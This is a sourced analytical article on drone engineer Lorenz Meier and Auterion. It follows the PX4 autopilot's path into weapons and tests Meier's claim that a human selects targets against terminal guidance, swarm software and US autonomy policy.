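# Lorenz Meier on human control and the ethics of autonomous weapons

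## From civilian autopilot to weapons supplier, 2008 to 2024

The engineer Lorenz Meier created PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, and is chief executive of Auterion, whose software guides strike drones in Ukraine. An autopilot is the onboard software that keeps the aircraft level, tracks its position and steers it along a route. Meier began developing PX4 in 2008 as a student in Zurich. By September 2026 Auterion and a Ukrainian partner, Airlogix, had begun mass production near Munich of more than 5,000 long-range strike drones for Ukraine. The German government placed the order, which people in the industry valued at about €300 million, according to *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026). In November, Singsit's *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (2026) reported plans for another joint venture, with the Ukrainian drone maker SkyFall.

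Meier has also said publicly that a human should choose the target and that the weapon may then complete the attack by itself. Three terms common in the debate about autonomous weapons help show how strict or permissive this position is.

A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge circles above a road, and its software picks out a truck. If the drone keeps circling until a person has looked at the picture and approved the attack, there is a *human in the loop*. If it starts its dive on its own while a person watches the screen and can call the dive off, there is a *human on the loop*. If it finds the truck, selects it and dives with nobody able to step in, the *human is out of the loop*. The aircraft and most of its software can be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in who decides to attack this particular truck, a decision called target selection, and in whether anyone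 can still stop the attack. A supervisor needs a working radio link to call off a dive, so an enemy who jams the link can turn a drone with a human on the loop into one with the human out of it.

### From ETH Zurich to Auterion

In 2008, Meier was a master's student at ETH Zurich and wanted a drone to navigate by computer vision, interpreting the images from its own camera. He later recalled in *The Sky's the Limit for Open-source Drone Tech*, an essay for the chip designer Arm, that nobody sold a drone that could carry the necessary computer. So he and 14 fellow students built one. They called their team Pixhawk, and in 2009 they won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for miniature aircraft.

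The students then released their software as open source. According to Auterion's own history of the project, other autopilot projects adopted MAVLink, the team's protocol for messages between a drone and the equipment around it, but in 2011 Meier's team scrapped three years of work on the flight software and started again. The fourth rewrite became PX4, which had its first stable release two years later. The name Pixhawk passed to the circuit board PX4 ran on, which the manufacturer 3D Robotics helped build and distribute. Since 2014 a non-profit, the Dronecode Foundation, has looked after PX4 and related projects. Meier is its chairman, according to a 2026 conference biography on Sched.

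By 2017 Intel, Qualcomm, Sony and GoPro had adopted PX4. MIT Technology Review put Meier on its list of young innovators that year, and Juskalian, in *Lorenz Meier, 32*, described the aim as drones that control their flight "with little or no user input". So the project aimed from the start for autonomy in flying, which meant avoiding obstacles and finding a good path. Also in 2017, Meier completed a doctorate on drone software architecture and founded Auterion with Kevin Sartori to maintain the open-source platform and help other companies build products on it. Meier's essay for Arm gives firefighting, search and rescue, and humanitarian aid as examples of the good that drones can do, and does not mention weapons.

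The Pentagon was an Auterion customer almost from the beginning, so "civilian years" is a loose label for this period. Little more than a year after the company's founding, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave it a 12-month, $2 million software contract focused on cybersecurity, according to Greater Zurich Area, the region's business-promotion agency. In September 2020 the Department of Defense cleared five small drones for purchase by the US military, on a standard that used Auterion's software. The company's own notice, *One Company Could Transform U.S. Drone Industry* (2020), describes the drones as unarmed. A year later Auterion named a new president for its government unit, and Crosby (2021), in *New President for Auterion's Government Solutions*, quoted Meier calling the appointment part of "a strategy we set in motion in 2020". Auterion's military business therefore began before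 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, though its work on weapons came later.

### Code that anyone can use

PX4 has a permissive licence, so anyone may copy the code, change it and sell the result without asking permission or publishing the changes. This is a large part of why PX4 spread. It also raises an ethical question even before anyone sells a weapon, because developers who release code this way cannot turn away a buyer, as an arms company can. The developers of ROS, a widely used open-source toolkit for robots, faced the same difficulty. They have pledged not to weaponize mobile robots, but they conceded on Robohub that their licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop others from doing so.

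In spring 2024 the Swiss public broadcaster RTS reported that the Israeli army was using PX4 and that the software had also turned up in Ukrainian drones. Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* gives the findings in English, via RTS's German-language sister SRF. Modules that run PX4 or its predecessor cost as little as €100. The United States had warned its partners in the Middle East that Islamic State could use the software in its own drones. The website Pluralia adds that Russian units had found the software in at least four cases in Ukraine, one of them in a drone carrying explosives, but this claim needs more caution than the rest because Pluralia retold the investigation second-hand.

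The air defence expert Xavier Tytelman told RTS that PX4 is attractive because a drone running it can keep flying towards its target after losing contact with the pilot. PX4 by itself only flies the aircraft, and whoever builds the weapon has to add the charge and any software that recognises a target. The findings therefore show that PX4 had become a component of weapons, but not that it was choosing whom to attack.

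Meier did not want to comment directly to RTS or SRF, but Auterion confirmed by email that it knew of the technology's use in conflicts. In a statement to SRF on 26 April, the company said that thousands of people around the world now use and develop the software. It wrote that PX4 and Pixhawk serve civilian transport and deliveries, but that people can also use them for military purposes, and "this applies to all dual-use technologies". ETH Zurich called the military use regrettable and said it had no legal means to prevent it. The Swiss economics ministry's export office thought that open-source controls probably fell outside the export rules, but software for use in war was on a list of banned exports, which left the legal position unclear.

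The company's reply was an accurate description of PX4 but a badly incomplete one of Auterion in April 2024. On 27 June Auterion (2024) launched Skynode S, a small computer and flight controller for strike drones, and announced that it had developed the product "over several months" and that Ukrainian customers had used it in successful engagements at the front. This work was almost certainly under way when the company answered SRF. The statement that Swissinfo printed describes military use as something other people do with free code, and does not mention a weapons product of Auterion's own.

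### The code of ethics, before and after

Auterion used to rule such products out. *Switzerland's drone dilemma*, a Swissinfo investigation from later in 2024, says the company went from "a non-weapons policy to military supplier" and adapted its code of ethics to match. An undated article by Greater Zurich Area, whose contents place it in autumn 2020, says Auterion's code "expressly excludes weaponized technologies", along with technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. The wording is the agency's and may not be the code's. But the article mentions this exclusion right after reporting that the Pentagon had chosen Auterion's platform for its small reconnaissance drones, so it is fairly clear that in 2020 the company would sell to armies, but not for weapons. It dropped that restriction at some point before launching Skynode S in June 2024.

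Auterion's *Code of ethics*, as of November 2025, has two parts. Under the first, the company chooses work that benefits society, which it describes as building on open standards, contributing its improvements to open-source projects and supporting universities. The second part has three clauses about customers and weapons, which serve quite different purposes.

Auterion promises not to withhold its technology from "democratic institutions that protect the freedoms we enjoy". This is a commitment to supply rather than a restriction, and it gives the company a reason to agree if an elected government asks for a weapon that selects its own targets.

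The company will work only with governments that are democratically elected and have a free press. Here there is a real limit, though its reach is uncertain, since Meier declined to tell Swissinfo which countries qualify apart from Ukraine and the United States. It also sits awkwardly with the promise to contribute improvements to open source, because whatever Auterion publishes is there for every other government to download. (A permissive licence does not oblige the company to publish everything, so it can keep its weapons software closed.)

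The last clause excludes technologies whose purposes contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The word "purposes" is important because destroying an invader's tank is a lawful purpose whether a soldier or a program picked out the tank. States have yet to agree on a rule about that difference.

The code therefore limits who may buy and for what purpose, but doesn't address how much a machine may decide. A drone with no human in the loop, sold to an elected government for use against an invading army, would pass all three clauses on a plain reading. Skydio, an American drone maker, does address autonomy in its principles, which promise to keep weapons off its drones and to "oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Customers and employees who want to know what Meier thinks about human control have to look at his interviews and the company's products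 instead of its code.

### A moral obligation to arm democracies

Meier justified the change by telling Swissinfo that the company has "a moral obligation" to provide liberal democracies with its products for their own defence. The company relied on the same idea in its June 2024 release and cited the code's promise not to withhold technology.

Taken a little further than Meier takes it, the argument would be that a democracy under attack has a right to defend itself, and that Auterion can make that defence more effective. It would add that if Auterion refuses, the attacker will not refuse in turn, so the people under attack will bear the consequences of the company's refusal. A user made this last point on a forum for ArduPilot, a rival autopilot. After a reply pointed out that the developers' code of conduct forbids weaponizing ArduPilot, the user wrote, "Somehow i don't think the russians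 will struggle with the moral dilemma". The thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, had begun with a question about electronic warfare in Ukraine.

Romeo Durscher, who served on Auterion's US management team from 2021 to 2023, does not believe morality drove the decision. He told Swissinfo that the company had struggled to sell to fire services and other public safety customers, and that investors wanted a market with "millions and millions of dollars" in it. He called it "almost a no-brainer" that Auterion would end up at the front in Eastern Europe. Five years earlier, he said, the phrase had been technology for peaceful purposes, and now it was technology to protect democracy, which he called "a feel-good statement".

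Durscher is only one former executive, and left the year before Skynode S came out, but the company's own account is fairly close to Durscher's. In the June release, Auterion attributes its move into weapons to "customers' needs and requests" as well as to the code of ethics. A commercial motive would not make the moral argument false, because supplying Ukraine could be both profitable and right. But it does give a reason to doubt that the principle predicts what Auterion will do next, since the company held a different principle in 2020, when its market was different.

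"As soon as your technology exists, there are risks of spillover," Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, told Swissinfo. Export controls are hard to enforce on software, and companies often go as far as the rules allow. If that is right, Auterion may be unable to keep a promise to supply only democracies. The American warning about Islamic State lends some support to this, but it concerned PX4, which was free to all long before Auterion sold a weapon, so the later decision to sell weapons didn't cause that spillover. The decision does add the risk that newer and more capable products will also leak through capture, resale or copying.

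Even if Meier's argument withstands both objections, it only addresses whom to arm. A duty to help Ukraine defend itself does not determine whether the drones should wait for a person's approval before they attack.

### Those who refused

ArduPilot is an older open-source autopilot whose developers adopted MAVLink and worked with Meier's team to run their software on Pixhawk boards, but they came to the opposite conclusion about weapons. Their code of conduct, dated 2 January 2018, commits developers to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot, 2018). It prohibits changing the software to support weapons, and also knowingly designing, testing or using an armed system that runs it, even outside the project. Maintainers can reject contributions that break these rules and ban the contributors. In August 2026 ArduPilot still described its aim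 as vehicles "for the peaceful benefit of all".

The rule applies only to people who join the development team, and the developers know that it doesn't cover users. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, one conceded that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and that the team "cannot do much other than not supporting them and not advertise them". Another admitted cringing at the feature for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because the calculation is the same as for a bomb. By July 2025, OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) was discussing the pressure that "high profile use" in the war might bring on the project.

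Holybro, which makes Pixhawk-type autopilot boards, has more control because it sells physical goods. The October 2025 version of its *Code of Conduct* rules out selling products for integration into weapons, guidance systems or target-locating systems. The ban also covers "military drones, military unmanned vehicles, or military robots", armed or not, so it is stricter than Auterion's 2020 policy. Holybro also refuses sales to Russia, Belarus, Iran and several other embargoed places, and asks customers to acknowledge the restrictions before they buy. A customer who lies about the purpose could presumably still get the boards.

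Both refusals apply equally to defender and aggressor. ArduPilot's developers give a Ukrainian engineer who wants to arm a drone no more help than a Russian one, and Holybro's ban on military drones has no exception for a country under invasion. Someone who accepts Meier's argument will see this as the main fault in such policies. The ArduPilot team seems to have chosen this neutrality deliberately. In the thread about electronic warfare, one member wrote, "we don't imply ourself in ANY war or conflict".

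The Dronecode Foundation, which Meier chairs, has instead supported military development. In July 2026 it held a two-day event at Auterion's factory in Manassas, Virginia, where engineers from 14 companies worked on MAVLink-Military, which adapts the students' old protocol for military vehicles (Dronecode Foundation, 2026).

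## The operator chooses the target and the drone completes the attack, 2024

Meier gave his clearest statement of a limit in June 2024, when Auterion launched Skynode S. He compared its level of automation with that of the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous," he said, adding that much more was possible "without allowing drones to autonomously pick targets". The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use* includes the remarks and credits Auterion and Forbes. Auterion's press release doesn't contain them, so they most likely come from Meier's interview with Forbes.

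Meier said much the same that week in Breaking Defense's *Skynode S*. He said Auterion did not let its drones pick targets because that would raise "a whole new set of ethical considerations". Designating the target is "a human decision", he said, "but everything from there is fully automated".

Both statements put the limit at target selection. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon also depend on target selection, according to Sari (2026), a legal working paper. But "serious concerns" is weaker than a promise to refuse, and Meier didn't explain the ethical considerations. Breaking Defense paraphrases him as calling autonomous target selection a much more complex problem technologically, legally and morally. Better software could remove a technical objection but not a moral one, so it matters which of these concerns is most important to him.

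### How terminal guidance works

Most of the small strike drones in Ukraine are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the camera feed. The last stretch of the flight is the hardest. A small drone carries little explosive, so a slight error means a miss, and jamming the control link takes less power as the drone nears its target. Meier said that Russian forces had put jammers on "every trench, every tank, every vehicle", as Magill reported in *New Technology Enhances UAV Performance in Ukraine*. A pilot attacking a tank therefore tends to lose the picture during this last stretch. Trees, buildings and hills can also block the signal when the drone flies low.

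Skynode S deals with this through terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. The operator marks the target on the video feed and turns on the software, which tracks the target through the camera and steers towards it, even if it moves. The camera and computer are on board, so the drone carries on when jamming cuts the link. Operators can switch to this mode about two-thirds of a mile (one kilometre) from the target, according to UAS Vision's *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report from late 2024.

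### One tank, three ways

Suppose a Ukrainian crew sends a drone after a Russian tank parked beside a farmhouse. The tank carries a jammer.

A pilot who flies the drone all the way chooses the tank, steers towards it and can turn away until the last moment, as long as the link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, but the drone also loses its guidance and will probably miss.

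With terminal guidance, the pilot looks at the picture, decides to attack a particular tank and marks it from a kilometre away, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can presumably still call off the attack while the link works, but once jamming cuts the link nobody can, and the drone flies on. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds. If the link is down and a farmer walks out of a house in that time, the pilot can't stop the attack and may not even see the farmer. This still counts as having a human in the loop, as the term is normally used, because a person approved the attack on that tank before the drone began it, even if nobody can cancel it afterwards.

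If the crew instead sends the drone to the area with an instruction to attack any tank it finds, the crew chooses the place and the type of target, and the software chooses the particular tank. Someone watching the feed could call off the dive, which would put a human on the loop, but only until the drone got close to the jammer and lost its link.

In the last few hundred metres, an attack by a drone without a link may look the same whether the pilot or the software chose the tank. Meier's limit concerns that earlier choice. A person who looks at the picture before marking the tank may notice the farmhouse, or see that the tank is already a wreck or belongs to their own side. The protection this gives depends on how good the picture is and how long the pilot has to look at it.

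### How often the drones hit

According to The Decoder, Meier said that drones with Skynode S hit their targets 100 per cent of the time in the first Ukrainian deployments, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for piloted drones that lose their link because of jamming. He did not expect the rate to stay that high, but thought it would remain well above that of drones without autonomy. In the press release, Auterion (2024) claimed an increase in success rates "from 20% to over 90%". Auterion also published a version of the release that omits these numbers and claims immunity to jamming only during the final approach. The Defense Post's *Auterion Unveils Drone Tech That Can Bypass Enemy Jamming* (2024) gives the company's figure as only "up to 90 percent".

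None of these accounts gives the number of attacks behind the percentages or cites an independent test. The release mentions hundreds of test flights and successful engagements at the front, but doesn't give the number of engagements. Meier told Magill that the technology was "combat-proven" but that he could not provide precise details of its use in the war. Without a sample size, we can learn very little from the 100 per cent figure. For example, a drone that hits three times out of four on average has nearly a one-in-four chance of succeeding in all of its first five attacks.

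Other estimates from 2024 make a large improvement plausible. Pilots said about one in five FPV drones hit their targets, according to UAS Vision, while Oleksiy Babenko of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone claimed that about nine in ten do once the autopilot is on. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator, put the current hit rate at 30 to 50 per cent and thought AI could raise it to 80, as Nover reported in *Ukraine aims to produce game changing drones*. But Babenko and Makarchuk both have an interest in the technology, and these figures don't all measure the same thing.

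Babenko's figure of nine hits in ten leaves out every drone that fails before its pilot can switch on the autopilot. He said Russian jamming of the video signal on the way to the target had recently become a problem. If 40 drones out of 100 failed on the way and nine in ten of the rest hit, the success rate per drone launched would be 54 per cent. Auterion didn't say in its release whether "over 90%" is a share of all launches or only of attacks in which the operator had marked a target.

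A drone that lands in an empty field and one that lands on a farmhouse both count as misses in a hit rate. For judging the ethics of the weapon, it would be more useful to know how often a drone hits something the operator did not mark, but neither Meier nor Auterion gave a figure for this in 2024.

### The Javelin and Directive 3000.09

The Javelin is a "fire and forget" weapon, which homes in on the operator's chosen target without further control after launch. The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

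The directive puts fire-and-forget weapons in the semi-autonomous category, provided that crews use them in ways that make it likely the seeker will find only the targets they selected. It also lets semi-autonomous weapons track targets and use terminal guidance, as long as the operator keeps the decision about what to attack. Skynode S fits this category when operators use it as Meier described, so the Javelin comparison is sound as a matter of American classification. (The directive binds the Pentagon and not Ukraine.)

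The directive, however, allows autonomous weapons with no human in the loop, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Meier's stated limit is stricter than the Pentagon's, since he has serious concerns about weapons that the Pentagon would consider approving. His limit is also commercially convenient for a Pentagon supplier, because weapons within it don't need the review, though there is no evidence that this was his reason.

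A weapon's category also depends on how an army intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that could operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack.

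Auterion designed Skynode S as an open system that can run other developers' apps, and Meier called the company's app store "the Android of drones". His 2024 remarks describe what Auterion's own software did. They leave open whether a customer could add an app that selects targets, and whether Auterion would try to prevent it.

The Pentagon's definitions may also change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, and asked what would reduce the risks if the new version limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

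### What the comparison leaves out

"None of this is new," Meier said of computer-guided drones in late 2024. "The difference is the price." Expensive missiles have used terminal guidance since the 1970s, but a Skynode cost about as much as an Android phone, and Ukraine was due to receive tens of thousands of them, according to UAS Vision. Even if only one drone in a hundred struck the wrong thing, 30,000 drones would do so 300 times. But some of these drones would replace artillery shells, which can't follow a moving target, so total harm to bystanders could still fall.

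The tracker can cause errors. Breaking Defense notes that computers find it hard to recognise objects that are camouflaged, poorly lit, moving or partly hidden. Meier said that Auterion had a "really, really good computer vision tracker", which could follow the target "even if it moves, if it turns, if anything changes". But if the marked tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side, the software could mistake the tractor for the tank and attack something that nobody selected. The directive would treat this as an unintended engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon. The weapon would stay in that category, because the category depends on what people intended it to attack. A missile's seeker can make the same kind of mistake, so the comparison with the Javelin still holds, but it doesn't show how often a cheap drone would make it.

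The tracker can also work perfectly while the situation around the tank changes. The crew might climb out and surrender, or civilians might run past. A Javelin gunner can't call back the missile either, but a Javelin covers a kilometre much faster than a small drone, which leaves less time for anything to change. The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to stay within the limits of time, place and circumstance that their operators intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or ask the operator. A jammed drone can't ask, so it would have to break off. Neither Breaking Defense nor Magill reports what Skynode S does if it loses its target after losing its link. Meier promises that jamming "doesn't interrupt the operation", but that doesn't establish what the drone would do in this case.

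The Javelin comparison fits least well when a drone with Skynode S visually identifies and then attacks a target such as a specific machine part in an oil refinery, a capability The Decoder describes in the same article. The system had been tested on larger Ukrainian drones, similar to the Russian Lancet and the Iranian Shahed, and Meier expected it to reach the front within weeks. A person may choose the target from a map or photograph before launch, and nobody has to look at the live picture before the drone dives. The software determines whether the object in front of the camera is the part the operator chose.

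An order to hit one particular part of one particular refinery is probably still human target selection, since the operator has selected an individual target and a refinery doesn't move. An order to hit any part of that kind, wherever the drone finds one, would be different. The directive says that "a general class of targets or a specific type of target" does not count as a specific target group, and gives a particular model of tank as an example. The same recognition software could therefore fall within Meier's limit or outside it, depending on how narrowly the operator defines the target. Even a narrow definition can broaden during the flight. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that the commander's original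 decision still covers each attack.

Breaking Defense reported, in the same article that quotes Meier's refusal to pick targets autonomously, that Auterion was also working on a version of Skynode S that would home in on radio and radar signals. The site wrote, without quoting Meier, that it should be possible to load such a drone with a library of enemy transmissions and launch it in the general direction of a radar or jammer to find and destroy it. American missiles have homed in on radars since the 1980s. When the crew fires at a particular radar it has already located, a person has selected the target. But if the crew knows only that some radar in the library is probably out there, the software selects the target, and on a plain reading of the directive the drone is an autonomous weapon.

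## Swarms and interceptors under one operator, 2025 to 2026

Meier's 2024 limit, that a person picks the target and the drone may finish the attack, is easy to apply when one operator sends one drone at one target. In September 2025 Auterion launched Nemyx, software that lets one person direct a swarm of drones that share information and coordinate their movements and attacks. The limit can still be met if a person looks at each target and chooses it. But armies want swarms mainly so that a few people can attack many targets quickly, which leaves less time to look at each one.

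### Who does what in Nemyx

Nemyx is an app for Auterion's drone operating system. Auterion (2025) said at the launch that a drone already running the system can join a swarm after a software upgrade, whichever company built it. After a test in Florida, Auterion (2026) said the operator could "assign objectives and authorize lethal effects" while the software navigated, kept the drones in formation, prevented collisions, and steered the drones in the final approach. In an earlier test near Munich, Nemyx also timed the attack and assigned the drones to targets.

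Suppose an operator marks four trucks and has eight drones. If the software sends two drones to each truck, it hasn't selected any targets, because a person chose all four trucks. If the operator marks twenty trucks, the software has to choose which ones to leave out. That is a more important choice, though a person has still approved every truck that gets hit. The difficult case is a drone whose truck has already been destroyed. Under Meier's limit, the software could send it to another marked truck but not to an unmarked one. Auterion doesn't explain in its announcements what Nemyx does in this case.

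### The tests in Hawaii, Munich and Florida

The largest of the three tests was a US Army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, with 20 small quadcopters. Kirkendall (2025), an account director at Auterion, writes in *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* that soldiers with no piloting experience were flying swarms from a single device within two hours of training. In one simulated attack, the operator found four light vehicles and marked them on the video using Pixel Lock, and the drones then flew to them and attacked "without further operator input". This is the 2024 arrangement with more drones, and it is the best evidence that Nemyx can work within Meier's limit.

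The Munich test in December combined eight FPV drones and two larger fixed-wing drones from three manufacturers. *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* (Biggs, 2025) reports that human operators set the target. Auterion (2025) says in its announcement that human operators guided the drones, but credits the swarm with the full "find, fix, and finish sequence". Finding a target comes before choosing it, so the software may have helped determine which targets the operators could choose from.

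In the Florida test, which Auterion announced in January 2026, one operator used three drones with armour-piercing warheads to destroy three targets at the same time. Meier also told Biggs (2026), in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*, that the company had demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps. He expects much bigger swarms, and said in Rozouvan (2026), *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, that Nemyx is built to support hundreds of drones.

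Almost everything known about these tests comes from Auterion, which ran them to win customers. None of the accounts gives the time an operator spent on each target, or mentions a wrong target or a cancelled attack. A test range also has no civilians who might walk into the target area. The tests are good evidence that the software can coordinate an attack, but they provide very little evidence about how well one person can judge many targets in a battle.

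### What Meier says about who picks the targets

At the launch of Nemyx in September 2025, Meier said that it "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". In December he said that software has to do the hard work "while humans make the decisions". In January 2026 he described the aim as "collapsing the kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, until the enemy has no time to react between the decision and the impact. In February he told McElroy, in *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive*, that a human operator still "decides the endpoint and the target".

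The December and February statements fit the 2024 limit. The January one also fits if taken literally, because Meier was talking about the time between the decision and the impact, and making a drone arrive sooner doesn't reduce the control of the person who sent it. But the kill chain also includes the decision. Once software has made every other step fast, the person is the slowest part of the chain, and a customer who wants more speed will have to shorten the time that person takes to decide.

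The September statement is the hardest to interpret. Software that identifies vehicles and ranks them by importance does much of the target selection. A person may then review the result and approve each attack, which would make the statement compatible with the others, but Meier didn't mention this step. Auterion's own wording is no clearer. The launch announcement describes a video of a swarm "autonomously engaging two separate tank targets", and Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx*, a product page, advertises "AI-guided targeting". Both phrases could describe drones that attack targets a person has marked or drones that find their own.

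The February statement doesn't completely clear this up. Meier was comparing a guided drone with one whose pilot loses the video signal, so he seems to have had single drones in mind. The reporter, not Meier, wrote that in a swarm "each drone makes its own choices". The company's account of the Florida test is better evidence about swarms. So is CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx* (2026), a German trade report on a drone launcher, which says that a human sets every target and the software takes over only afterwards.

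The most plausible reading of the arrangement Meier describes is that Nemyx may help to find and rank targets, but a person has to approve them before an attack. That would put the human in the loop, although Meier doesn't use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop" in these interviews and announcements. This reading leaves open how much choosing the person does. They might select a tank by searching a video and marking it, or they might only press "approve" beside a tank that the software found, in which case they authorise the attack but the software does most of the selecting.

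### A Swedish drone and a Ukrainian swarm

In September 2026, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and attacked a target inside an area people had drawn on a map. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells the report, adds that the test took place in January over a snowy range, with Scaleout Systems software on a BAE Systems drone. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People set the limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot with a working link stood by but never stepped in.

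That puts the human on the loop, and out of it if the link fails. The drone clearly went beyond Meier's limit, because nobody chose that vehicle. Yet "identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes" would accurately describe what it did. Nemyx, as Auterion describes it, differs from the Swedish drone in requiring human approval after it prioritizes targets and before it neutralizes them, so it matters that Meier left that approval out.

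Swarmer, an American startup whose software Ukrainian units have used in combat, does include this step. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical swarm of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a zone for the swarm to search and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. The drones then calculate which bomber should attack and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining bombs.

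Even so, two features of Swarmer's system weaken the operator's control after the order. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed, so one approval can cover several strikes, and people may arrive or surrender between them. The operator can also transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to make enemy interference harder, so an order to abort might be delayed by most of a minute. Auterion's swarms could have a similar problem, since the drones communicate directly with each other and can keep coordinating after they lose contact with the ground station.

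People in the Ukrainian military make the decisions to attack, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, but CSIS thinks their role could shift towards "higher-level supervision". In a swarm, a person might then approve a plan for the whole attack instead of each target.

### "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots"

Meier's main argument for swarms is about manpower. He told Biggs in January 2026 that Ukraine has a huge pool of trained FPV pilots, and that the United States, Britain and Germany can't create one quickly. "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots," he said. If each soldier can direct many drones, an army needs far fewer pilots for the same number of attacks.

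This is a good argument for automating the flying. Learning to pilot an FPV drone by hand takes a lot of practice, while the Hawaii exercise suggests soldiers can learn to direct a swarm in an afternoon. If one operator could handle 20 drones, 500 operators could do the work of 10,000 pilots.

But a pilot both flies the drone and judges what it is about to hit, and Nemyx replaces only the flying. An army could use some of the people it saves to check targets, and they wouldn't need to know how to fly. Swarmer's users seem to have done something like this. The software cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three, according to The Decoder, but typical missions involve only three to eight drones, so there is still at least one person for every three drones. The shortage of pilots doesn't explain why one person should judge twenty targets alone.

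### Three seconds for each target

If a swarm's cameras find twenty vehicles on a road and one operator has a minute to approve the attacks before the vehicles disappear into a forest, the operator has at most three seconds for each vehicle, including the time to switch between pictures.

Three seconds is probably enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but hardly enough to check whether the tank is already a wreck, which side it belongs to, and whether the people beside it are soldiers. An operator with so little time would mostly be confirming what the software suggests. Meier could still say truthfully that a human decides the target, but the decision would protect the people near the road much less than it did when a pilot had one drone and one tank to think about.

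These numbers are only an illustration. Three targets in a minute, as many as the Florida operator had, would leave 20 seconds each. An army can also add more reviewers, keep the drones circling for longer or let some of the vehicles go, but each option has drawbacks that grow with the swarm. If the operator takes a fairly careful 30 seconds over each of the twenty vehicles, the last approval comes after ten minutes. Meier said in December that leaving the decisions to humans and the rest to software is how to "maintain control without slowing down the fight". That may well be true with three targets, but with twenty, real control slows down the fight unless more people share the work.

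The operator could save time by approving all twenty vehicles at once. If they have already looked at each one and marked it, the single button only starts an attack on targets that a person selected. This differs from approving a whole list that the software drew up. If the software is right about 19 vehicles out of 20 and its mistakes are independent, a list of twenty will contain at least one mistake about 64 per cent of the time, and the operator has to notice which vehicle it is. An order to attack any military vehicle on the road for the next ten minutes would be broader still and would break Meier's limit.

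Meier hasn't said how many targets one person may approve, or how quickly, and his plans make the question more pressing. He told Biggs that Auterion was building a command system that would let a commander use launchers already in position "to really mass fire". The Nemyx launcher, which Auterion presented in October 2026, can stay in the field for months or years on external power with no crew beside it. Any vehicle with Auterion's technology can send it target data and make it launch one drone or a swarm, according to CPM Defence Network. The person who sets the targets may therefore be far from both the launcher and the target.

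### Interceptors

Auterion has also moved into interceptors, drones that destroy other drones in the air. Meier said in July 2026 that the first version is deliberately simple (Biggs, 2026, *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*). A soldier points the interceptor at "an identified threat" and launches it. In October the German Army tested Auterion's Talon, which a soldier fires from a launcher shaped like a rifle. *Auterion Developed Talon Interceptor With Rifle-Style Launch System* (Safronov, 2026) describes it as a fire-and-forget weapon, though Auterion's ground station has a function for aborting missions. A person picks the target in both cases, so these weapons fit Meier's limit at least as well as the strike drones do.

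Meier called this the "crawl" phase of a crawl, walk, run plan. He expects fixed systems to follow on the roofs of places like airports, stadiums and government buildings, and thinks they could be economical "because you don't have to manage it all the time". He didn't say whether each launch would need a guard's approval, go ahead unless a guard stopped it, or happen without anyone's involvement.

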